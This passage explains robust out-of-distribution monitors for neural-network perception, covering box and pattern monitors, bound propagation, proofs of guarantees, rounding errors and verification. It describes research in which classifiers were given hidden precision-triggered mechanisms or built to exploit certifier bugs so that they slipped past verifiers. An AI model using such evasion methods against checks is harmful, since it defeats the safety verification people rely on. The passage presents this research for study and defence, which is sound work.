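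If a diagram becomes too large, an engineer can store the words in a plain table instead. The 2023 overview describes monitors that keep complete patterns in an array and compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor. For words with open bits, a second array can mark which bits are fixed, so the comparison ignores the others. With 50,000 training inputs and 40 neurons, the two arrays take up half a megabyte, and they grow only in proportion to the number of words. However, the program has to compare each new pattern with every stored word, whereas a diagram takes at most one step per bit.

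### Several bits per neuron

One bit records only which side of the threshold a value is on. Cheng therefore also describes a version with more bits, in which each neuron has several thresholds and the code says which interval its value falls into. With two bits and thresholds c₁ < c₂ < c₃, the codes are:

- 00 for values up to c₁
- 01 for values between c₁ and c₂
- 10 for values from c₂ to c₃
- 11 for values above c₃

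For a robust monitor, the program gives each neuron the set of all codes whose intervals overlap [l, u]. These intervals are always adjacent, so only ten sets are possible: four with one code, three with two, two with three, and one with all four. The word for a training input then stands for every combination that takes one code from each neuron's set.

Suppose both neurons in the example have the thresholds 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 16 possible words. The plain monitor stores two, 01 01 for A and 11 01 for B. With symbolic bounds, each neuron's set near A is {01, 10}. Near B, the sets are {10, 11} for z₁ and {00, 01} for z₂. Each input contributes four words and they share one, so the robust monitor stores seven. With IBP, each neuron's set near A is {00, 01, 10}, and the robust monitor stores 11 of the 16 words.

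With finer codes, the IBP monitor no longer accepts everything. For instance, it warns whenever z₂ exceeds 0.8. It also warns on the input (0.68, 0.55), whose vector (1.00, 0.46) lies inside both robust boxes. That vector combines a high z₁, as near B, with a fairly high z₂, as near A, and a single box cannot exclude such a combination. But the top code has no upper limit, so with z₂ at 0.1, the monitor accepts a z₁ of 5, which both boxes would reject.

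Cheng notes that the two-bit monitor can reproduce either of the simpler ones with suitable thresholds. To reproduce a box, the engineer sets c₂ and c₃ to its lower and upper limits and c₁ to minus infinity, so that the code 10 means "inside the box". For a robust monitor, these limits must come from the robust box. If the engineer used the plain box's limits, the bounds of some training inputs would extend past them. The code for "below the box" would then enter the stored set, and the monitor would accept arbitrarily low values of that neuron whenever the other neurons' codes matched.

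The diagram can handle sets of codes much as it handles don't-care bits. In Cheng's example, three neurons have the sets {00, 01}, {01, 10, 11} and {10}, which combine into six words. The diagram uses five nodes to check that the first neuron's first bit is 0, that at least one of the second neuron's bits is 1, and that the third neuron's bits are 1 and 0.

However, extra bits per neuron reduce the number of neurons the diagram can cover. At the practical limit of around 200 bits, two bits per neuron leave room for 100 neurons. The 2023 overview notes that the number of differing bits also stops being a sensible measure of distance. The codes 01 and 10 belong to neighbouring intervals but differ in both bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the codes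 000, 001, 011 and 111 for four successive intervals, so that each step changes exactly one bit. These codes would also suit a robust monitor, because one word with don't-care bits can describe any set of neighbouring intervals. For example, 0–1 stands for 001 and 011. The third bit per neuron lowers the limit to 66 neurons.

### Several boxes

The empty space inside a single box can be dangerous, and the robust version adds more of it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues looked at the corners of a box, where every neuron is close to its lowest or highest recorded value. A box over 40 neurons has about a trillion corners, so most of them contain no training data. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they sampled ten vectors from each of 1,000 corners far from all training data. The network classified many of these vectors as a particular digit with high confidence, and the monitor would have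 accepted them all.

Giving each cluster of training vectors its own box reduces this space. Henzinger and colleagues find the clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups vectors around a chosen number of centres. They increase this number until adding another cluster no longer brings the vectors much closer to their centres. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure the space saved by dividing the single large box into equal cells. In their example with five vectors, two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells.

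In a robust monitor, each training input's whole bound must fit in one box, whereas a plain monitor's boxes only have to contain the training vectors. The easiest way to ensure this is to cluster the ordinary activation vectors, then build a box for each cluster from the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound of its members.

Clustering has to keep the two ends of each bound together, because separating them can make the monitor warn on a training input. For example, the symbolic bounds near A run from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). If the first point ended up in a box of its own and the second in a box with B's bounds, A's own vector, (0.3, 0.3), would lie in the gap between the boxes, and the monitor would warn on A.

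With one box each for A and B, the accepted area in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.32 under symbolic bounds, but only from 0.96 to 0.80 under IBP. Clustering helps less when the bounds are loose, because the boxes extend further into the space between the clusters. Both monitors now warn on (0.68, 0.55), which the single-box monitors accepted.

Wu and colleagues warn that very small clusters increase the computation and overfit the monitor to its training data. A plain box around a single vector has no width and accepts only that vector. A robust box around a single input still covers that input's whole neighbourhood, so the construction can tolerate smaller clusters. Smaller clusters still increase the computation, because the program may have to compare a new input with every box.

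### Choosing the layer, the place of the change and its size

An engineer has to choose the monitored layer k, the perturbation layer k_p and the perturbation radius Δ before the construction starts.

A later layer k usually separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, but the bounds pass through more layers to reach it and tend to become looser. The engineer can also monitor only some of the layer's neurons. For their stop-sign monitor, Cheng and colleagues chose a quarter of the 84 neurons by how strongly each influenced the network's output for that class. Being selective also helps in robust pattern monitors, because a neuron whose bit is open for nearly all training inputs takes up room in the diagram and hardly ever causes a warning.

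The perturbation layer can be the input (k_p = 0) or any layer before k. A later layer leaves fewer layers in which the bounds can loosen, but it changes what the monitor guarantees. Δ is a change in pixel brightness at the input but a change in neuron values at a hidden layer, which doesn't translate directly into a change in the camera image. The same value of Δ also covers different input changes depending on the layer. In the example, raising both inputs of A by 0.1 raises h₁ by 0.2, so Δ = 0.1 at the hidden layer does not include every input change of 0.1.

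Cheng gives no rule for choosing Δ. A reasonable starting point is to photograph an unchanging scene several times and measure how much the pixels differ. The largest difference matters because an image is outside the neighbourhood if even one pixel changes by more than Δ. A moving shadow can change a few pixels a lot, and a Δ large enough to cover it would allow the same change in every other pixel. The neighbourhood also lets each pixel vary independently, while a change in lighting tends to make many pixels brighter or darker together. Many of the images that a larger Δ adds are therefore ones the camera will probably never record.

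### What construction and operation cost

Building the monitor takes one bound propagation per training input. With IBP, this takes little more computation than building a plain monitor, and the program can compute each layer's |W| once and reuse it for the whole training set. Engineers can use an existing library, auto_LiRPA, instead of writing this code themselves. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) relies on it to train networks with the same formulas.

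Symbolic bounds take far more computation than IBP bounds, but a program need not compute them for every input. If an input's IBP bounds already fit inside the current box, tighter bounds could not change the box, so the program can skip the symbolic calculation. For the remaining inputs, it can compute both kinds of bounds and keep the tighter limits. The final box is exactly the same as if it had done this for every input. For patterns, the program can likewise skip the symbolic calculation when an input's IBP word has no open bits or adds nothing to the stored set. The time saved depends on how many inputs lie near the edge of the box or close to a threshold.

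The engineer has to repeat the construction if retraining changes any layer up to k. Changes to later layers don't affect the stored bounds. In their 2022 work on corners, Cheng and colleagues retrain only the layers after the monitored one so that the existing box monitor stays valid.

At run time, a robust monitor does the same work as a plain monitor of the same type. It computes no bounds, because the stored set already allows for perturbations. Slow symbolic bounds therefore delay the monitor's construction but not its warnings.

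## What do a warning and a silence then prove?

A warning from a robust monitor proves more than one from a plain monitor, which shows only that the new input was not in the training set. Cheng states the stronger result for robust monitors as a lemma. Let P(x) stand for the values that an input x produces at the perturbation layer k_p, so that P(x) is x itself if k_p = 0. Then:

**Lemma 1.** If the robust monitor warns on an input w, no training input v satisfies |Pⱼ(w) − Pⱼ(v)| ≤ Δ for every coordinate j.

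The contrapositive is more useful in operation. If some training input lies within Δ of w at the perturbation layer, the monitor does not warn on w.

### The proof

Cheng doesn't write out the proof, but it is short. Suppose that v is a training input and that P(w) differs from P(v) by at most Δ in every coordinate.

1. P(w) is then one of the changed vectors that the program allowed for when it computed the bounds for v.
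2. The layers from k_p + 1 to k turn P(w) into the activation vector of w. Because the bounds are sound, the value of every neuron j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ.
3. The stored set contains every vector within the bounds of v. In a box monitor, Lⱼ ≤ lⱼ and uⱼ ≤ Uⱼ, so w is inside the box. In a pattern monitor, the bit of w is 1 wherever lⱼ > cⱼ and 0 wherever uⱼ ≤ cⱼ, which matches the stored word, and all other bits are open. With several bits per neuron, the code of w is one of those stored for v, because its interval overlaps [lⱼ, uⱼ].
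4. The monitor therefore stays silent on w.

The proof requires only that the bounds are sound. It holds regardless of how wide they are, how the network was trained, or where w comes from. So the lemma is not evidence that a monitor is useful, since a monitor that accepts every input also satisfies it.

In the running example, the box built from symbolic bounds warns on (0.44, 0.04), which proves that neither A nor B lies within 0.1 of that input. Silence doesn't prove that a training input is near. The input (0, 1) differs from B = (0.3, 0.7) by 0.3 in each coordinate, yet both have the hidden values (1, 0) and the activation vector (0.9, 0.1). Any monitor on this layer therefore gives the same result for both.

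### Perturbations inside the network

With k_p = 0, Lemma 1 measures distance in pixel values, so anyone can check it by comparing two images. With a higher k_p, it measures distance in neuron values, and the guarantee extends to inputs that look unlike any training input, provided the first layers map them to values close to those of a training input. In the example, (0, 1) and B count as identical if the hidden layer is the perturbation layer.

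An engineer can roughly convert Δ back to a distance in pixel values. As in IBP, a neuron changes by at most the largest change in its inputs times the sum of its weights' absolute values, and ReLU never increases a difference. In the example, this sum is 2 for both hidden neurons, so inputs within 0.05 of each other have hidden values within 0.1 of each other. A warning with k_p = 1 and Δ = 0.1 therefore also proves that no training input lies within 0.05 of the input that triggered it. For several layers, the engineer has to divide Δ by the product of each layer's largest sum, so in a deep network the resulting pixel radius will probably be too small to be useful.

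### How far the guarantee reaches

Lemma 1 covers the neighbourhoods of training inputs, and ordinary new images rarely lie in one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) found that even the two most similar images of the same handwritten digit differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest radius used for such images in the 2021 verification competition. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang et al., 2024) reports that neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.2 contain none of the test images.

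For a digit monitor with Δ = 0.2, the lemma would therefore not rule out a false alarm on any of the 10,000 test images. The monitor may well be silent on nearly all of them, because late layers bring similar images together and the stored set is larger than the lemma requires, but only a measurement can show that. The lemma fits best in the setting the idea came from, where a camera records the same scene again in slightly different light.

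For unseen inputs, an engineer can get only a statistical guarantee. If a finished monitor is silent on 3,000 fresh images drawn independently from the intended conditions, its false-alarm rate under those conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Frames from a single drive resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

Cheng concludes that the robust monitor warns only on inputs that are "genuinely distant from the training data set". This claim is too strong, because a single dead pixel in the camera can void the guarantee.

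The lemma also holds whether or not the network's answer is right. Geng, Le and colleagues show an altered training image of a one, with no pixel changed by more than 0.2, that their network classifies as an eight. By the lemma, a robust monitor on that network with Δ = 0.2 and a single stored set could not warn about this error.

The lemma does not keep warnings stable either. The symbolic box in the example warns on (0.701, 0.2), where the second activation is 0.502, but accepts (0.699, 0.2), where it is 0.498. Noise or an attacker can remove such a warning with a tiny change to the input, and preventing this requires a separate method.

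### One stored set per class

Cheng's construction puts all training inputs into one set. Step 3 of the proof no longer works if the monitor keeps a separate set for each predicted class, as many plain monitors do.

Let v be a training input of class c, and let w lie within Δ of v. The set for c contains the bounds of v. If the network also assigns w to c, the monitor checks that set and stays silent. If the network assigns w to another class, the monitor checks that class's set instead. That set might not contain the bounds of v, so the monitor may warn.

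For example, suppose the network labels an input "high" if z₁ exceeds 0.6 and "low" otherwise, so A is "low" and B is "high". With Δ = 0.2, the box for "high" comes from B alone and spans [0.5, 1.3] × [−0.3, 0.5]. The input (0.75, 0.38) is within 0.2 of A, but its activation vector is (0.66, 0.6), so the network labels it "high". The monitor compares this vector with B's box and warns because the second value, 0.6, is above the box's upper limit of 0.5.

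To keep the guarantee, the engineer can certify that the network assigns the whole neighbourhood of v to class c. The program continues the bound propagation to the output and checks that the score for c always stays above the others. With Δ = 0.1, symbolic bounds can certify A because they give z₁ an upper bound of 0.5. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.7, so it can't certify A even though every input in the neighbourhood is "low". The guarantee holds only for the training inputs that pass this test.

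Another option is to add the bounds of v to the set of every class that the output bounds don't exclude. The monitor then checks a set that contains the bounds of v whatever class the network gives w, so the proof works without certification. However, the sets overlap more, and loose output bounds could add the bounds of one training input to almost every set.

Some engineers may prefer the weaker guarantee. A monitor with a separate set for each digit would compare the altered 1 from Geng, Le and colleagues with the 8s, so it might catch the error.

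### Rounding errors

The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after most operations, and the result can depend on their order. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If an engineer builds a monitor on a graphics processor and the vehicle runs the network on a different chip, the same image may produce slightly different activations. Even a plain box can then warn on a training image, because its sides pass exactly through recorded values.

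Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that interval bounds contain the deployed network's values if the program computing the bounds adds numbers in the same order as the network and follows the same precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, as it often does on parallel hardware, the bounds fail for some inputs. The same applies to symbolic bounds and zonotopes.

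They also show how an attacker could exploit the gap. They gave a digit classifier a hidden mechanism that detects the precision of the arithmetic. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested detected the mechanism, because each analysed the network at the precision where it was accurate.

Rounding errors seem to be tiny in networks that nobody has tampered with. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program that certifies a network's labels using exact fractions, so its own calculation doesn't round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for cases where the program's certificates fail because the network itself rounds. For three normally trained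 networks in single precision, these failures appeared only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. In half precision, the radii rose to between 4×10⁻⁴ and 9×10⁻³. A search around ordinary test images at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3 found no failures in single precision.

Murray then manipulated the weights, adding a million to every neuron of one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now found failures for 24 of the 9,549 certified test images. These certificates concern labels and use a different distance measure from Δ, but the same kind of rounding error can affect a monitor's bounds.

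Adding a small margin to each side of the stored interval solves the problem if the margin is large enough. Suppose e is an upper limit on how far the deployed network's activations can differ from their real-number values anywhere in a neighbourhood. If the program stores [lⱼ − e, uⱼ + e] instead of [lⱼ, uⱼ], Lemma 1 holds for the deployed network too. The 2023 overview by Cheng and colleagues adds a small adjustable margin to each side of a plain box, but does not derive it from rounding errors. Murray's method computes a limit of this kind for the output of fully connected ReLU networks, and the whole certification takes milliseconds per input.

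The margin has to be calculated carefully, though. GPUPoly, a symbolic verifier that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's single-precision networks because its allowance was so large.

The program also has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Researchers don't always do this. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives results in ordinary double precision and repeats only one group of certificates with controlled rounding.

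Ordinary software errors may well be a greater risk than rounding. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists cases where a verifier analyses a slightly different network from the one in use, for example because the exported copy pads images differently. Its system reduces this risk by using the same definition of the network to run it and to check its bounds.

Bugs in the verifier are another danger. Tobler and colleagues found one in an earlier certifier and built a network to exploit it. The certifier certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and safe from attack, but the researchers found successful attacks on 8,682 of the certified images.

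An easy way to check a monitor is to run the finished system on the vehicle's own hardware, using the training images and randomly changed copies within Δ as inputs. A single warning would disprove the guarantee, although silence would not be enough to prove it.

### What silence proves

Silence proves only that the activation vector lies in the stored set. The input may still be unlike anything in the training data, as (0, 1) shows. Silence becomes more informative if a verifier has proved something about every vector in the set.

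Assume-guarantee verification splits the network at the monitored layer. Before deployment, a verifier searches the monitor's stored set for an activation vector that the remaining layers would turn into an unsafe output. If there is none, every input that doesn't trigger a warning has a safe output, because its activation vector is in the set. Unlike Lemma 1, this argument covers unseen inputs, however far they are from the training data. But if an input's activation vector is outside the set, the monitor warns and the proof doesn't apply to that input.

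The split also makes the verifier's task much smaller, because the verifier can ignore the image, which may have millions of pixels, and all the layers up to the monitored one.

### The Audi network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a network developed by Audi. The network reads camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a vehicle to follow. They wanted to show, for instance, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

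The condition "the road bends to the right" is practically impossible to write as a formula over pixels. A small additional network was therefore trained to detect right bends from the activations of a late layer. The verifier then searched for an activation vector that the small network classifies as a right bend and for which the main network produces the unwanted output.

They also had to decide which activation vectors the verifier should consider. They chose the range of activations in the training data, which came from a section of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. Starting from every possible image produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images with no texture. The monitor's task is to warn when activations leave that range while the vehicle is driving.

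With this set-up, they proved that the network never outputs a far-left steering direction on a right-hand bend as long as the monitor is silent. They could not prove that it never outputs straight ahead there. They suspect the network itself is the main reason, in which case a better proof method would not help.

Recording only the smallest and largest value of each neuron was often not enough. In some cases, they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which rules out many combinations of values that fall inside the box but don't occur in the data.

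The running example shows why this helps. Suppose a final layer computes a steering value y = z₁ − z₂, and y is unsafe above 1. Written in terms of the hidden layer, y = 0.8 − 2h₂. Since h₂ is never negative, no input whatsoever can push y above 0.8. A verifier that sees only the boxes for Δ = 0.1 cannot know this:

| Stored set | Smallest y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 0 | 0.8 |
| Robust box, symbolic bounds | −0.4 | 1.2 |
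| Robust box, IBP | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Either robust box plus the range of z₁ − z₂ | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Both robust boxes contain the vector (1.1, −0.1), for which y is 1.2, so the proof fails. Once the set also limits the difference z₁ − z₂, it excludes this vector and the proof succeeds.

The Audi study used a plain set. In a robust monitor, the limits on the difference must also allow for perturbations, or the monitor could warn near a training input. If the monitored layer has no ReLU, the program can treat the difference as an extra neuron whose weights are the differences between the two neurons' weights. In the example, this neuron is 0.8 − 2h₂, and even IBP bounds it exactly, at [−0.4, 0.4] near A and 0.8 near B.

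The weak point of the proof for the Audi network is the small additional network. If there is a probability γ that the road bends to the right and the small network misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the adjacent lanes, the small network did barely better than chance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute this to late layers dropping information that the main network doesn't need for its output. They don't report how often the monitor would warn on the road, so it is unclear how much driving the proof covers.

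For a single image, such a proof adds little, because the vehicle could run the small network on that image and check the computed waypoint directly. But with the proof, the engineer knows before the first drive that any far-left suggestion on a recognized right-hand bend will come with a warning.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues use activation patterns in a similar way. A digit's pattern consists of the neurons, from any hidden layer, that are on in at least a share δ of that digit's training images, or off in at least that share. The other neurons can be on or off, like don't-care bits. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every input that matches the pattern.

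The table adds up their counts for the ten digits. It shows how many of the 10,000 test images match the pattern of their own digit, and how often an image matches the pattern of another digit.

| δ | Matches with own digit | Matches with another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A smaller δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. For the digit one, the pattern with δ = 1 matches 1,124 of 1,135 test images, or 99%. The proof fails for this pattern because the verifier found images that match it and lie within 0.2 of a real image of a one, but receive a different label. With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that every input matching the pattern, anywhere in the input space, receives the label "one". This pattern matches only 959 of the test images, or 84%, so a monitor that used it would give a false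 alarm on about one in six ordinary images of a one.

They also checked whether one input can match the patterns of two digits. With δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits, but with δ = 0.99 they proved that none exists for any pair. This matters for monitors with one set per class, because an input that fits two sets would pass the check with either label.

Even a proved pattern doesn't show that a label is correct. The 24 images that match another digit's pattern at δ = 0.99 have activations that look typical of the wrong class. If the verifier has proved the pattern such an image matches, the network is certain to mislabel the image, and a monitor would accept it.

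The method worked less well on small colour photographs. A convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons had no usable pattern at δ = 1. The verifier could prove patterns only when inputs were also restricted to a fixed radius around a given image. At a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, it succeeded for three of seven images, and it tested only one wrong label for each.

### A larger set makes the proof harder

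Enlarging the stored set can add vectors that lead to unsafe outputs but can't remove any, so it can invalidate a safety proof but can't make a failed proof succeed. A larger Δ extends Lemma 1 to more inputs, but the safety proof must then cover more vectors.

In the example, suppose y is also unsafe below −0.5. With symbolic bounds, the smallest y in the robust box is −4Δ, so the proof succeeds up to Δ = 0.125. With IBP, the smallest y is −8Δ, so the proof succeeds only up to Δ = 0.0625. For the same Δ, both boxes give the same guarantee against false alarms under Lemma 1, so the extra space in the IBP box only makes the safety proof harder.

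How much an enlargement harms the proof depends on where it adds space. Geng, Wang and colleagues enlarge a pattern that a verifier has already proved by removing neurons from it one at a time, keeping each change only if the proof still succeeds. For the digit zero, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of matching test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. A monitor using the new pattern would give far fewer false alarms, and the label would still be proved whenever the monitor stayed silent.

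The search needed 751 calls to the verifier, each limited to five minutes. A faster version that opens many randomly chosen neurons at once needed 33 calls and reached 93.0%.

This success doesn't carry over directly to robust monitors. Geng, Wang and colleagues can add space wherever the proof still holds, while Lemma 1 requires the set to contain the bounds of every training input, even where including them could make the proof fail. Their method also depends on a verifier that can handle the network. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, they could estimate patterns but not prove them.

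*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that replaces the fixed set with one it recalculates while the system runs. The monitor works with a controller whose safety argument is itself a neural network. It calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and verifies the safety argument for those states only. Each verification has to finish before the next observation arrives. The paper demonstrates the method on a satellite rendezvous, where the state consists of a few physical quantities. Predicting the next camera image this way would be much harder.

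An engineer with a fixed monitor could store two sets of activations, a small one for which the safety proof succeeds and a larger robust one. If an activation is in the small set, its output is proven safe. If it is outside both sets, the monitor gives a warning. If it is only in the larger set, the monitor stays silent without proof that the output is safe, and the engineer has to decide whether the vehicle should continue normally or, for example, slow down.

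## How much detection power does the enlargement cost?

A robust monitor can never detect an unusual input that the corresponding plain monitor misses. Suppose an engineer builds both on the same layer of the same network, with the same training inputs, thresholds and grouping into classes or clusters. Every training input belongs to its own neighbourhood, as the case in which nothing changes, so sound bounds always include its actual activation vector. This has the same consequence for both kinds of monitor:

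- In a box monitor, each training input's actual value on neuron j lies between its bounds lⱼ and uⱼ. The robust box therefore extends at least as far as the plain box on every side.
- In a pattern monitor, each fixed bit of the robust word equals the bit in the input's actual pattern, and an open bit allows both values. The robust set therefore contains every pattern in the plain set.

Every warning from the robust monitor is thus also a warning from the plain one. With IBP, the bounds only widen as Δ grows, so a larger Δ can remove more false alarms and detections but can't add any.

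The argument fails if the two monitors group the training inputs differently. In the running example, the input (0.55, 0.35) produces the vector (0.6, 0.2). The single plain box accepts this vector, but a robust monitor with separate symbolic boxes for A and B warns. The extra detection comes from using two boxes, so a fair comparison would give the plain monitor two boxes as well.

### Three inputs that the enlarged monitor can miss

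Inputs R, P and Q lie outside the neighbourhoods of A and B for Δ = 0.1, and the plain monitors warn on all three. A robust monitor may miss each one for a different reason.

**R = (0.05, 0.80)** differs from B by 0.25 in the first coordinate and produces (0.75, −0.05) at the monitored layer. The input (0.20, 0.65), which is within 0.1 of B, produces the same vector. By Lemma 1, the monitor has to be silent on (0.20, 0.65), so it has to be silent on R too. Better bounds or a different shape of stored set can't change this, because the two inputs are identical at that layer.

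The engineer could catch R by giving up part of the guarantee. At Δ = 0.07, the symbolic box starts at −0.04 for the second neuron, so the monitor warns on R but also on (0.20, 0.65). Monitoring an additional layer would avoid this loss. Yahiaoui and colleagues monitor the weighted sums of fully connected layers before ReLU, which retain information that ReLU removes. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is −0.75 for R but stays between −0.6 and 0.6 near A and B. A robust box on the hidden layer's weighted sums would therefore warn on R and still accept both neighbourhoods.

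**P = (0.42, 0.28)** produces (0.46, −0.06). Inputs near A give a second value of at least 0.1, and inputs near B give a first value of at least 0.7, so no input in either neighbourhood produces this vector. The single symbolic box still accepts it because the first value is normal near A and the second is normal near B. Separate symbolic boxes for A and B would reject it. The 2023 overview by Cheng and colleagues illustrates the same problem with two clusters of training vectors and an unusual input in the empty part of the box around them.

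An on-off pattern monitor with its threshold at zero can't catch P. The pattern of P is 10, and the monitor has to store that pattern because some inputs near B also have it. Two bits per neuron can help, depending on the thresholds. With the earlier thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, P still shares its word with inputs near B. If the engineer moves the middle threshold to 0.6, P's word differs from the words of those inputs and the monitor warns.

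**Q = (0.60, 0.03)** produces (−0.04, 0.30). The monitor warns with the symbolic box, whose lower limit for the first neuron is 0.1, but accepts Q with the IBP box, whose lower limit is −0.1. Near A, the true lower limit is 0.3 − 2Δ, so a monitor with exact bounds would accept Q only when Δ is at least 0.17, the distance from A to Q. The IBP limit is 0.3 − 4Δ, so the IBP monitor accepts Q once Δ reaches 0.085. The looser IBP bounds reduce detection power without adding a guarantee. Tighter bounds or a differently trained network can reduce this loss.

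The table shows the result for each stored set. "Exact sets" means storing precisely the vectors that the two neighbourhoods can produce, which is feasible in this small example.

| Input | Plain box | Exact sets | Two symbolic boxes | One symbolic box | One IBP box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | warns | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| P | warns | warns | warns | silent | silent |
| Q | warns | warns | warns | warns | silent |

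R also shows that two reasonable requirements for a monitor can conflict. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) requires that every input a monitor accepts belong to the human-specified operating domain. If R is outside that domain and (0.20, 0.65) is inside it, no monitor on this layer alone can satisfy both this requirement and Lemma 1.

### How much each reason costs in the example

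The example is small enough to calculate the losses exactly. Suppose both input values range from 0 to 1, and count every point outside the two neighbourhoods as unusual. If unusual inputs are spread evenly over that region, the detection rates are:

| Stored set | Area among activation vectors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 0.12 | 97.8% |
| Exact sets | 0.16 | 84.8% |
| Two symbolic boxes | 0.32 | 82.6% |
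| One symbolic box | 0.60 | 75.0% |
| One IBP box | 0.96 | 65.2% |

The plain box also warns on 87.5% of the points inside the neighbourhoods, while all the robust versions accept all of them. Removing these false alarms lowers the detection rate by at least 13 percentage points with any method. Using a single box lowers it by almost 10 more points, as does using the loose IBP bounds.

The area of the stored set is a poor guide to the number of missed detections. Moving from the plain box to the exact sets adds only 0.04 to the area but causes the largest single loss of detection power. Near B, the exact set is a line segment with no area, but 18% of all possible inputs produce a vector on it because ReLU discards the difference between them. In other places, extra area causes no missed detections. For example, the symbolic box includes the vector (1.1, −0.1), which no input can produce.

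A real network will have different proportions, since it has far more neurons and its unusual inputs are not evenly spread. An engineer can investigate the cause of a particular missed detection by comparing its vector with the bounds of individual training inputs:

- If it lies outside every input's bounds, the shape of the combined set is to blame.
- If it lies inside some input's IBP bounds but outside all the symbolic ones, the IBP bounds are too loose.
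- If it lies inside some input's symbolic bounds, the loss may be unavoidable. A perturbation of a training input that produces the same vector would prove this, but a search can fail to find one that exists.

### Don't-care bits add up quickly

A word with m don't-care bits matches 2ᵐ patterns. If 50,000 training inputs each contribute a word over 40 neurons with 20 don't-care bits, the stored set covers at most about 5% of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns. With 25 don't-care bits per word, the same number of words could cover every pattern if they overlap little. With 30, 1,024 words would be enough, provided they fix the same ten bits in every possible way.

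Similar images leave similar neurons undecided, so the words from real images probably overlap heavily, which would make the stored set much smaller than these limits. But heavy overlap can also mean that the same neurons are undecided in nearly every word, and the monitor can then detect an unusual input only through the other neurons.

The average number of open bits can therefore be misleading. The engineer should also check how often each neuron is open and which words have the most open bits, since a single fully open word stops the monitor from ever raising a warning. Both counts are available as soon as the monitor is built, without collecting any unusual images.

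### Corners without training data

The mostly empty corners of a box contain an enormous number of combinations like P. Cheng and colleagues (2022) developed a way to find these combinations in plain boxes. They mark a thin strip at each end of every neuron's interval. A corner consists of one strip per neuron, so d neurons give 2ᵈ corners. A corner is unsupported if it contains no training vector.

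Each training vector lies in at most one corner, so the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits can occupy at most 60,000 of the digit monitor's roughly one trillion corners. The traffic-sign monitor in the same study has 84 neurons and about 2 × 10²⁵ corners.

No program could list that many corners, so Cheng and colleagues work with a decision diagram:

1. They translate each training vector into a string of bits, using the three-bit codes introduced earlier, with 000 for the lower strip and 111 for the upper one.
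2. They store the strings of all training vectors in the diagram.
3. They build a second diagram for all corners, which are the strings that contain only 000 and 111, and subtract the training strings from it. The number of operations needed to build this diagram grows only in proportion to the length of the strings.
4. They also remove every corner that differs from some training string in no more than a chosen number of bits. The corners that remain are far from all the training data.

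For example, if a training vector over two neurons has the string 011000, the filter removes the corner 111000 because it differs from that string in only one bit. If a monitor has several boxes, the method also discards corners of one box that lie well inside another.

The corner vectors that the digit network labelled so confidently all differed from every training string in more than three bits. It's unclear how often real images produce such vectors. Cheng and colleagues first tried to work out which part of an image drives each neuron to its extreme values, so they could assemble an image for a given corner. This failed because the parts overlapped. On a 20 km/h sign, much of the area responsible for a neuron's highest value also produced its lowest. They then changed existing images step by step to move the activations towards a chosen corner. This sometimes worked, and in one case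 an altered image of a 1 reached a corner and the network labelled it 4. With thin strips, the search often had difficulty reaching a specific corner, but this doesn't prove that no image can reach it.

These experiments used plain boxes. A robust box typically has even less support at its corners, because its sides lie beyond the recorded activations. With strips 0.1 wide, two of the four corners of the plain box in the running example contain a training vector, while none of the symbolic box's corners do. They are not all equally worrying, however:

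| Corner of the symbolic box | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|
| Low z₁, high z₂ | Inputs near A, so Lemma 1 requires it |
| High z₁, low z₂ | None at all |
| Low z₁, low z₂ | Only inputs outside both neighbourhoods, such as (0.42, 0.12) |
| High z₁, high z₂ | Only inputs outside both neighbourhoods, such as (0.68, 0.58) |

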